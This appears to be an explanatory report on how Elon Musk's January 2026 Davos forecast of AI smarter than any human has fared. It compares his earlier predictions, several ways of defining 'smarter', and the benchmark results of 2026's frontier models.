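# How Elon Musk's January 2026 forecast of AI smarter than any human by year-end fared

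## What Musk said at Davos, and what he had predicted before

On 22 January 2026, Elon Musk told the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, that there might be artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than any human by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he founded xAI, which makes the Grok AI models. He had made similar predictions for years, with different dates. As of 6 December 2026, neither Davos deadline has passed, so it is too early for a final verdict. Much of the evidence is already available, but how it bears on the forecast depends on Musk's exact words.

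Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is AI far above the best humans in nearly all mental tasks, but since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models with each other and sometimes with people. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

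At Davos Musk spoke of neither AGI nor superintelligence. His word was "smarter".

### The conversation with Larry Fink

Few people expected Musk at Davos. He had mocked the Forum for years, and in December 2022 he said he had turned down an invitation because the event sounded "boring af". *Elon Musk predicts robot-majority future in first Davos appearance* (Brezar, 2026) describes him as a last-minute addition to the programme, a day after President Trump's speech. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock and the Forum's interim co-chair, interviewed him. The Forum's own write-up, *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (Akram, 2026), calls the discussion "at times somewhat awkward". Most of it was about robots, solar power and rockets.

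The forecast about AI came near the end. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Fink asked what success with AI or space technology would look like in 10 or 20 years, and whether Musk felt surer about the next three years than about the next five or ten. Musk said he did not know what would happen in ten years. After mentioning the rate at which AI was progressing, he said that before 2026 was over "we might have AI that is smarter than any human". He then gave an outer limit: "I would say no later than next year." He said AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" "probably by 2030 or 2031, call it five years from now."

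Musk made these three claims with different degrees of confidence. He said only that AI smarter than any human "might" exist by the end of 2026, so its absence then would not contradict him. He prefaced "no later than next year" with "I would say", but that claim would still be wrong if no such AI existed by the end of 2027. His claim about 2030 or 2031 compares AI with all humans combined, and nothing that happens in 2026 or 2027 can settle it.

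Musk did not say what he meant by "smarter", at which tasks, or how anyone could tell that it had happened. He gave no argument for the date beyond that passing mention of the rate of progress. Earlier in the conversation he had said that the cost of AI was dropping almost from month to month and that the output of AI chips was growing exponentially, which could be taken as support. But he had also said that electricity supply was growing far too slowly to keep up, so that "maybe even later this year" the industry would produce more chips than it could switch on. He never connected this bottleneck with the forecast. He may have seen no need to, since he described electricity as the limit on *deploying* AI, and one very capable system could run in one data centre even if others lacked power.

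Fink did not press him. He said they had only a few minutes left and asked what had inspired Musk as a child. Musk ended the session by advising the audience that, for quality of life, it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". Free Malaysia Today's *Musk makes Davos debut with promise of robots for all* (2026) presents this as a caveat to his forecasts. That reading seems generous, since Musk was talking about how to live and did not withdraw any of his predicted dates.

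### From "might" to "will"

Some press coverage dropped the "might" from Musk's forecast. The title of NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026) omits the word, although the article quotes it correctly. Free Malaysia Today said in a subheading that the AI boom "will create" AI models smarter than any human by the end of the year, and it began its quotation from Musk just after "might", so readers could not see that he had hedged. Brezar wrote for Euronews that Musk had predicted AI "would become" smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026.

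Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026) kept Musk's uncertainty about 2026 but presented his later date as certain. It quotes him as saying "Definitely by next year", words that do not appear in the Forum's transcript. Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026) kept a hedge but put its own paraphrase in quotation marks. A second report from the Indian broadcaster, NDTV's *Davos 2026* (2026), departs furthest from the transcript. It says Musk stated that AI was *already* "smarter than any individual human", which nothing in the transcript supports. Akram and the business news site Quartz both kept "might".

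Musk's exact wording affects how the forecast should be scored. Headlines that left out his "might" made him sound fully committed to 31 December 2026, which he was not. Judging him on "might" alone would be too lenient, though, because he immediately gave another date that he did commit to. The journalists who dropped the hedge had some excuse, since Musk had been saying much the same thing for almost two years, often with less caution.

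### The earlier dates

Musk once expected AI to take much longer. In 2016, researchers at Oxford and Yale asked hundreds of academics and industry leaders when AI would do any task at least as well as humans, and arrived at 2060. Musk replied on Twitter in June 2017, "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo." According to *Elon Musk's wildest predictions about the future* (Chirinos, 2022), he argued that the 2060 estimate assumed linear progress, while actual progress was exponential.

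Three years later he had shortened his forecast to less than five years. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk* (2020) dates the remark to a July 2020 interview with the New York Times, which also ran as The Irish Times' *Elon Musk*. He said AI would by then be "vastly smarter than humans", and cited his experience working with AI at Tesla as the reason for his confidence. He added that this did not mean everything would go to hell, only that things would get "unstable or weird". In 2022 he gave a later date, telling Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, as Fortune (2022) reported.

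In 2024 Musk made several forecasts for 2025. In March he posted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" and probably smarter than all humans combined by 2029, as quoted in the Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024). On 8 April, in a live conversation on X with Nicolai Tangen, head of the fund that invests Norway's oil wealth, he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Elon Musk*, 2024). The Irish Times (2024), which carried the Financial Times's report, noted that this forecast depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up, a condition he did not repeat at Davos.

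The Tangen conversation is the most useful of the earlier versions because Musk gave an argument for his prediction. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes it at length. Musk said that the amount of computer hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months, and that there were "many, many software breakthroughs" on top of that. He called the curve "insane". This somewhat supports a forecast of rapid progress, but it doesn't establish the end-of-2025 date, because Musk did not say how much ability a tenfold increase in hardware would produce, or how far along the curve AI would surpass the smartest human.

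He also came closer to defining AGI that day than he did at Davos. He described it as "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it "probably in the next year", then "within two years", as Quartz reported at the time. This moved the deadline from the end of 2025 to the spring of 2026 within one conversation. He also gave two versions of his larger claim about humanity. The first was that the total computing power of AI would exceed that of all humans, which is a statement about quantity. The second, a much higher bar, was that AI would be smarter than all humans working together with the help of computers. At Davos he did not say which he meant.

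Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of such claims, offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI would not be smarter than humans by the end of 2025, and another chief executive offered $10 million. Musk did not respond to Marcus. Quartz also reported Marcus's objection that computers have in some sense been "smarter" than humans for decades, and that Musk therefore needed to say more clearly what he was predicting. The objection also applies to the Davos wording.

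In May 2024, Google product manager Logan Kilpatrick asked Musk how long it would be until AGI. "Next year," Musk replied, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). At an investment conference in Riyadh that October, he said AI would be able to do anything a human can do in one or two years, and what all humans can do combined about three years after that (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, 2024). The two years for the first prediction ended in October 2026.

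During 2025, Musk moved the date to 2026. Y Combinator's *Join us at AI Startup School* lists him among the speakers at a June event for computer science students in San Francisco. At the event, he defined digital superintelligence as being smarter than any human at anything, and said he expected it that year or, if not, certainly the next. This was the strictest wording he had used, and it came seven months before Davos. In September, he said on the *All-In* podcast that AI could be more intelligent than any individual human by 2026 and than all humankind by 2030, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025). Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported the same expectation for the smartest human. In December, Gizmodo, citing Business Insider, reported that Musk thought xAI itself could achieve AGI within the next couple of years, maybe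 as soon as 2026.

Musk's forecasts may not all describe the same event. AI that can do anything a human can do need not be smarter than the smartest human, and people who talk about AGI can mean either. But the forecasts in which Musk compared AI with a single human are similar enough to set side by side. When he spoke to Tangen, the end of 2025 was about 21 months away. At Davos, the date he thought possible, the end of 2026, was only 11 months away, but the date he was prepared to commit to, the end of 2027, was 23 months away, slightly further off than in the earlier forecast. His date for AI smarter than all of humanity also slipped, from 2029 to 2030 or 2031.

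The forecast for 2025 can be judged without defining "smarter". It failed by Musk's own standard, because three weeks after that year ended he still spoke of AI smarter than any human as something to come. He gave further dates later in 2026.

### What Musk has riding on it

Musk competes in the field whose future he predicts. He co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2015 and left in 2018 after falling out with its chief executive, Sam Altman. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that July he announced xAI. By July 2025 xAI had released Grok 4, which it called the "world's most powerful AI model", as Fortune (2025) reported. At Davos the Forum billed Musk as xAI's chief technology officer, alongside his posts at Tesla and SpaceX. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

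Musk made several of the forecasts while xAI was trying to raise money. When he spoke to Tangen in April 2024, he was seeking billions of dollars for the company at a valuation of $18 billion. By the Riyadh conference that October, xAI was reportedly in funding talks at a valuation of about $40 billion. Morris (2024) warned in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially when they concern products he is trying to sell. Gizmodo argued that making AGI seem always close helps attract investment in AI.

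Fundraising may partly explain Musk's short forecasts, since investors have more reason to fund a laboratory if they think smarter-than-human AI is a year away. It cannot be the whole explanation, because he made his "less than five years" forecast in 2020, three years before he announced xAI. He also gave that forecast as a warning, and had been calling AI "our biggest existential threat" since 2014.

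## What "smarter than any human" could mean as a test

Scoring a forecast fairly requires a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for judging whether the forecast came true. Musk gave none at Davos. Anyone writing one for him has to decide which systems count as "AI", what makes one mind "smarter" than another, and whether "any human" means each person taken as a whole or the best person in each field. An AI with the same results can pass under one set of choices and fail under another.

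### Which AI, and how much help it may have

Companies can copy a model perfectly and run as many copies as their computers allow, so it is hard to say where one AI ends and a team begins. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They avoid having to separate individuals from groups by requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts. That standard doesn't help with Musk's forecast for 2026, which compares AI with one person at a time. Still, it seems reasonable to count a team of copies of one model as one AI, since Musk put no limit on how much hardware the AI could use.

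A collection of unrelated specialist programs, such as one that plays chess, one that predicts the shapes of proteins and one that translates, might together beat the best human in many fields, although none could do the others' work. Metaculus (2023), a forecasting site that runs long-standing questions on when AGI will arrive, excludes such collections by requiring "a single unified software system".

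Musk said "we might have" such an AI, which suggests that an unreleased model would count. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, argue that a demonstration of ability should be enough, because a company may hold back a capable system for legal, ethical or safety reasons. But outsiders can't test internal models, and the Metaculus questions require developers to announce the system publicly. A workable compromise is to count only those abilities of an internal model that outsiders can check. For example, mathematicians can check a published proof without using the model that found it, but no one outside a company can check its unsupported claim that an internal model plans projects better than any manager.

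Human guidance is harder to deal with, because a person chose the problem in nearly every AI result. Morris and colleagues' classification has a category for general-purpose systems that aren't AI, and their example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that farms out small tasks to people. An AI that relied on an expert for every important idea would be close to that category. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a procedure for judging claims that AGI has arrived, finds that one prominent family of AGI definitions doesn't make clear whether performance prompted by a person is enough. One possible test for Musk's forecast is whether a good human expert could have reached the same result with the same help. If a mathematician supplied the central idea and the AI filled in the details, the result shows what the two can do together, but most of the credit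 belongs to the AI if the mathematician only picked the problem and told it to keep trying.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in search engine or code editor, and giving human participants the same tools. They admit the awkward consequence that adding a tool could make a system count as more intelligent, rather like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

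The test must limit the human's tools, however. A person who can consult the AI can always pass on its answer, so no AI could ever be smarter than a human with access to it. Genewein and colleagues address this problem in their definition of superintelligence by giving their hypothetical human experts only the technology of 2010. For the Davos forecast, the natural comparison is with a person who may use books and ordinary software but not AI.

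### Four readings

People often call each other smart without specifying a test, and among people this works fairly well. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) notes that standard intelligence tests, when properly applied, all measure approximately the same thing. Someone who does well on one tends to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common element *g*, the general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" largely without drawing on that work.

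AI models' abilities are far more uneven than people's. A model can be excellent at mathematics and poor at something most children can do, a pattern researchers call "jagged". The choice of tests can therefore decide whether a model or a person ranks as smarter, though it often makes little difference when comparing two people.

We can state the possibilities exactly if we suppose an agreed list of fields in which the AI and every person each have a score from 0 to 100. A(f) is the AI's score in field f, and P(f) is person P's score in the same field.

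On the one-field reading, the forecast is true if an AI outperforms every human in at least one demanding intellectual field:

In at least one field f, A(f) > P(f) for every person P.

On the whole-person reading, it is true if an AI outperforms each individual human when all kinds of mental task are weighed together. This requires a weight w(f) for each field, with the weights adding up to 1:

For every person P, Σ w(f) × A(f) > Σ w(f) × P(f), where Σ means the sum over all fields.

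On the every-field reading, it is true only if an AI outperforms the best human in every kind of mental task:

In every field f, A(f) > P(f) for every person P.

An AI that passes the every-field reading also passes the other two, but an AI can pass the whole-person reading and still fail the one-field reading. Suppose an AI is the second-best mathematician in the world, the second-best lawyer, the second-best novelist and so on. It passes the whole-person reading because no human comes close to that combination, but it fails the one-field reading because someone is better in each field. If an AI beats every person overall however the fields are weighted, including when all the weight is on one field, then it must beat every person in each field. Someone who insists on the every-field reading is therefore in effect requiring the AI to win under every weighting, instead of letting anybody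 choose one.

On the paid-work reading, the forecast is true if an AI can do remote professional work at least as well as the people now paid for it. Few of those people are the best in the world, and the AI only has to equal them. A tester would give an AI and a professional the same project and ask a judge whether the AI's result is at least as good. The tester would still have to set a pass mark. Matching the professional on half of all projects is impressive, but it may not be reliable enough for a client who needs a particular project done.

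### A worked example

A simple example has three fields, two people and one AI. Person A is brilliant in the first field and weak in the other two, and person B is strong in the second.

| | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 95 | 40 | 50 | 61.7 | 49.5 |
| Person B | 40 | 90 | 60 | 63.3 | 73.0 |
| AI | 98 | 70 | 55 | 74.3 | 66.8 |

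The AI passes the one-field reading, since its 98 beats A's 95. It fails the every-field reading, since B beats it in both of the other fields. It passes the whole-person reading by 11 points if the fields are weighted equally. With the same scores but weights of 10% for field 1, 50% for field 2 and 40% for field 3, it fails that reading, scoring 66.8 against B's 73.

If field 1 carries more than about 26% of the weight, the AI beats both people however one divides the rest. Below about 8%, B always wins. In between, the result depends on how the remaining weight is split between fields 2 and 3. Two people could therefore agree on every score in the table and still reasonably disagree about whether the AI is smarter than B.

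The method of averaging also matters. A plain average lets a very good score make up for a very bad one, which some researchers think is wrong for measuring intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under a range of averages that differ in how much weak fields lower the total. In the example, the AI would win even if only the weakest field counted, because its worst score is 55 and each person's worst is 40.

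### A chess engine, a calculator and a specialist who can't run an errand

Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades. Morris and colleagues class the program Stockfish as "superhuman", their highest level of performance, though only as narrow AI. If chess counts as a demanding intellectual field, as it seems to, the one-field reading was true long before Musk went to Davos, so he can't have been predicting that.

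One way to fix the reading is to require that the winning system be general-purpose. A frontier model that outdoes every living mathematician would then pass, and Stockfish would not. The condition is reasonable because Musk was plainly talking about the general AI models that companies like his are building. Stockfish fails the whole-person reading even without this condition, because a score of 100 in chess and 0 in nine other equally weighted fields would average 10.

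Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, draw a more radical conclusion from chess. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. They say we think of ourselves as general because we can't see our own blind spots. If they are right, any list of human activities is biased towards humans. But Musk's forecast is about being smarter than a human, so such a list is probably still the right one to use.

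A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, yet nobody thinks it is smarter than a human, usually on the grounds that arithmetic doesn't take intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that memory and numerical calculation once counted as hallmarks of human intelligence, and stopped counting when they proved trivial for machines. If critics can remove a field from the list as soon as a machine wins it, no AI will ever pass the one-field reading, which is a good reason to settle the list before looking at the results.

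The calculator also shows why the scores need a ceiling. If the arithmetic score were the number of sums done per second, a cheap chip would score in the millions and win the whole-person comparison even with zeros in everything else. IQ scores don't solve the problem, because they only place a person relative to a larger group, and a machine may be far outside the range of any human group. With a ceiling of 100, the calculator gets only 100 for arithmetic. But the ceiling also hides how far ahead an AI might be in its best fields.

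If a brilliant mathematician couldn't manage to buy groceries, most of her neighbours would still say she is smarter than they are, even though they could all do the shopping better. In ordinary speech, then, a person can be smarter without being better at everything, and intellectual achievement matters more than errands. This is evidence against the every-field reading.

An AI may not deserve the same indulgence. The mathematician can recognise her neighbours, remember what happened yesterday and learn the bus route if someone shows her twice. Nobody tests her on these abilities, because nearly all adults have them. An AI that fails at the groceries may be failing because it lacks one of them altogether, which would make its failure more serious than hers.

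### How published definitions compare

Researchers have proposed many definitions of general intelligence in machines. None matches Musk's phrase, but several show what it would take to turn one reading of it into a real test.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is the purest version of a whole-person comparison. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is any situation that a computer could simulate and that gives the agent rewards. In symbols, the universal intelligence of an agent π is

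Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves the weight. Simple environments therefore count for far more than complicated ones: an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much.

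Under Legg and Hutter's measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue rightly has very low universal intelligence, because it scores extremely high in one fairly complicated environment but low in nearly all the others. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher overall, because it can learn a little almost anywhere.

The weights are harder to accept as a guide to what Musk meant. Legg and Hutter call the weighting of different areas a fundamental problem and settle it with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decision-making but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Applying it here would be odd, because fields like law and medicine take long descriptions and would hardly count. Nobody can compute K exactly, either.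 Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Universal intelligence can't settle what happened by the end of 2026, even in principle, unless people first agree on an approximation.

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring skill at all, because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it enough training data. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. ARC Prize, which runs puzzle tests based on this idea, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. In the worked example, the AI's 98 in field 1 beats A's 95, but if the AI needed a million books and A needed twenty,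 Chollet's definition may well favour A. This is a serious objection to equating high scores with intelligence, but it isn't a natural account of "smarter than any human", because people usually call someone smart for what they can work out now, without asking how many books it took. The readings can accommodate part of Chollet's point by including the ability to learn something new among the fields.

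Morris and colleagues come closest to Musk's wording. They grade performance and generality separately, and their highest performance grade is "outperforms 100% of humans". They use "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reaches that grade across a wide range of non-physical tasks. This seems similar to the every-field reading but is less strict, because a system earns a grade by performing at that level on *most* tasks. An AI that beat the best human in 80 fields out of 100 would qualify, but the AI in the worked example, which does so in one field out of three, would not. The lower grades compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so "Competent AGI" means doing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks.

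Morris and colleagues recognise only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised this and proposed five, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. More degrees would make it easier to describe an AI that beats everyone in a dozen fields but not in most, though it would still be unclear how many fields Musk had in mind.

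*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, drawing on the theory behind most modern IQ tests. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain new things. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed only those two results, so there is no official score for the models of 2026.

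This score is a limited test of Musk's forecast because each ability is capped at 10%, and 100% means equalling a highly proficient educated adult. An AI that was better at mathematics than anyone alive would get no extra credit for it. Even a score of 100% would therefore not show that an AI was smarter than any human, while an AI that scored 57% could still meet the forecast on the one-field reading. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is one choice among many and that a total can mislead. For example, an AI with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. Multiplying GPT-5's ten scores together and taking the tenth root, instead of adding them, would reduce its total from 57% to 0 because one of the scores is zero.

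Burnell and colleagues would test an AI together with its built-in tools, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard some of these tools, such as a search engine that makes up for unreliable recall, as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. For a forecast about what AI can do, Burnell and colleagues' approach seems fairer, as long as the people in the comparison can use the search engine too.

Burnell and colleagues' own plan comes closest to a practical version of the every-field reading. They list ten mental faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare an AI on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The most demanding result they describe in detail is a place in the 99th percentile on all ten. They mention a stricter standard, equaling or beating the best person in the sample on every faculty, but warn that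 it is hard to tell how reliable a maximum score is. So far they have illustrated the plan only with hypothetical systems, and they say several faculties still lack good tests.

Even scoring at the 99th percentile would leave an AI well short of "smarter than any human", because one adult in a hundred is tens of millions of people worldwide. A random sample of a few thousand people is also unlikely to include the world's best mathematician or novelist. To show that an AI beats every person, a tester needs other evidence, such as comparisons with world records or results on problems that leading experts have tried and failed to solve. Such evidence exists mostly for single fields, so the one-field reading is much easier to check than the others.

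The two Metaculus questions set lower bars. The easier one requires a system to complete tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily do, including a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. The harder one includes a two-hour version in which participants can also exchange images and audio and the judges actively try to expose the machine. Its tasks only have to be ones that at least some humans can complete. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder question's criteria. Both Metaculus questions have specific resolution criteria, which Musk did not offer. But an AI could meet them without being smarter than the smartest human at anything, so a "yes" to either would not prove Musk right.

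Genewein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. That bar is far higher than the one in Musk's forecast for 2026 and much closer to his separate forecast about humanity as a whole. They place a system that matches but does not exceed human experts across a broad range of tasks between AGI and superintelligence. Musk's forecast for 2026 also falls somewhere in that gap.

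### Which reading fits Musk's words

The whole-person reading fits best. When someone says that a girl is smarter than anyone in her class, they mean that she is ahead of each classmate overall. She needn't be top in every subject, but being top in just one usually isn't enough. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk went straight on to contrast "any human" with "all of humanity collectively", which suggests that he was thinking of people one at a time. In 2024 he had spoken of "any single human" and "any one human". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Tells Davos He Is an 'Alien'* also presented the forecast this way, reporting that AI would outperform "any single human".

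An argument Musk took part in during 2025 may also hint at what he meant by "smarter than any human". According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected the claim that human intelligence is specialised. They maintained that the brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable. Someone who thinks of intelligence as one general capacity will naturally compare minds as wholes. This is only a hint, since Musk was talking about brains and not about his forecast.

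The every-field reading has good support, mostly from Musk himself. In June 2025 he defined digital superintelligence as smarter than any human *at anything*. He quite possibly meant the same thing at Davos and just used fewer words. Business Today took him to mean "smarter than the smartest", which can also suggest a comparison with the best person in each field.

But at Davos he didn't say "at anything", and he predicted that AI would surpass humanity as a whole four or five years later. An AI that beat the best specialist in every field would already have gone a long way towards that. The every-field reading also compares the AI with an imaginary composite of the world's best chemist, best comedian and best negotiator. And it is almost impossible to confirm, because the forecast would be false if some person still beat the AI in a single neglected field. It is still useful as an upper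 limit, because nobody could reasonably deny that an AI that passed it had met Musk's condition.

The one-field reading is the most generous to Musk, but it is a weak account of what he said. He described an AI that is smarter, without naming a field. Unless the AI must also be general-purpose, the forecast read this way was already true before he made it. The reading's great advantage is that evidence can settle it, especially when an AI solves a problem that every human who tried had failed to solve. People also sometimes call a person the smartest alive because of one extraordinary achievement. Still, success in one field is best treated as something the forecast would lead us to expect, not as enough to make it true.

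Musk did not mention jobs in his sentence at Davos, so the paid-work reading has the least support in his wording, though it has a respectable history. OpenAI's charter, as Morris and colleagues report, defines AGI as largely independent systems that do better than people "at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues trace the idea to Nils Nilsson, who proposed in 2005 that machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people get paid for. Musk's October 2024 forecast of AI that can do anything a human can do would also cover paid work.

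Morris and colleagues object that economic value leaves out abilities such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, or captures them only indirectly. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a tester would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks. The second objection seems too strong, because a tester can take a fair sample of projects, much as a pollster samples voters. The more serious problem is that the paid-work reading measures something other than being smarter. An AI could match ordinary professionals at everything without surpassing the best person at anything, and a genius might be a poor employee. The paid-work reading is useful because real projects demand breadth and reliability, which a test in one field can't show.

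That leaves the whole-person reading as the best interpretation, though it also has the largest gap, because nobody has agreed on how to weight different abilities. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no exact meaning, because people differ so much and there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of time or resources. The same problems apply to "smarter than any human", but they don't make every comparison arbitrary. An AI passes for practical purposes if it leads under almost any sensible weights, but not if it leads only when mathematics and programming make up most of the total. Anyone who says that an AI has become smarter than any human should therefore be ready to say how much its best fields have to count for that to be true.

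## The leading AI models of 2026 and their scores on general tests

Every overall score for an AI model depends on which fields someone chose to include and how they weighted them. Together, the scores published by several organisations show roughly how far AI advanced in 2026, but they are less useful for comparing AI with people. Some only rank models against one another, and the others mostly compare them with ordinary people or working professionals, not the best in the world.

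### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2

When Musk spoke on 22 January, three public models were almost level at the top of the Intelligence Index, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 50 on version 4.0 of the index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 48, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

The top-scoring model then changed several times. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini scored 57, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. By 31 May, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to a Chinese copy of the ranking, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*. The best score had risen by about 11 points in under five months on the same version of the index, 4.0, that was used in January.

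Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* recounts that a strictly limited release began in early April. The public got that level of ability on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, according to LMMarketCap's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic sells each of these models under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is the same model for approved organisations.

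OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with those words. OpenAI said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, which its charter defines by economically valuable work. That claim is much closer to the paid-work reading than to anything Musk said at Davos, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in making it.

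Four more releases followed in the autumn. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was out by late October. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November. A day later Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly above Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

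Fable 5.2 is probably the strongest of these, though its advantage depends on the task. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that for most everyday purposes it would not be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company. He recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. He also noted that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, had called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

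### Grok falls behind

Musk's company produced none of the year's leading models. It released Grok 4.5 to the public on 9 July (PYMNTS, *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model*, 2026). Later that month, Musk said Grok 4.6 would follow around 7 August and Grok 4.7, with 2.1 trillion parameters, a few weeks later (Mullick, *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away, Grok 4.7 to follow*, 2026). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough guide to its size. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis ranked Musk's company fourth among AI developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

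On 10 November someone asked Musk whether Grok 4.8, then unreleased, could beat Claude Opus 5.5. He answered, "Not as good," and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in two or three months.

As of 6 December, neither model has had a general release. Musk said in mid-November that some users were getting Grok 4.8 and that it needed another week or two of polishing, but that time has passed (Schock, 2026, *Grok 4.8*). Some people read a pale "9" in a teaser image as a sign that the model will launch on 9 December. The company has not confirmed this or published any benchmark results.

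Grok 5 is much later than planned. In November 2025 Musk described it as a model with 6 trillion parameters and gave it about a 10% chance of achieving AGI. His company planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). He had also promised that it would be the world's smartest AI on every measure. In April he said that the company's Colossus II data centre was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5. He has since said that his engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software that trains and runs the models. Colossus II also supplies computing power to Anthropic under an agreement that covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

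This shows that Musk's dates are unreliable even for a product he controls. It doesn't count against the Davos forecast, because he said that "we" might have such an AI, not that he would build it. Two or three months from 10 November is January or February 2027, so if AI smarter than any human exists by the end of 2026, by his own estimate it almost certainly won't be Grok.

### Indexes that compare models with models

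Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model 65 points on the current Intelligence Index, which put it first. GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place a week later. Fable's 65 and January's 50 come from different tests, so the difference does not show that AI became 30% more intelligent.

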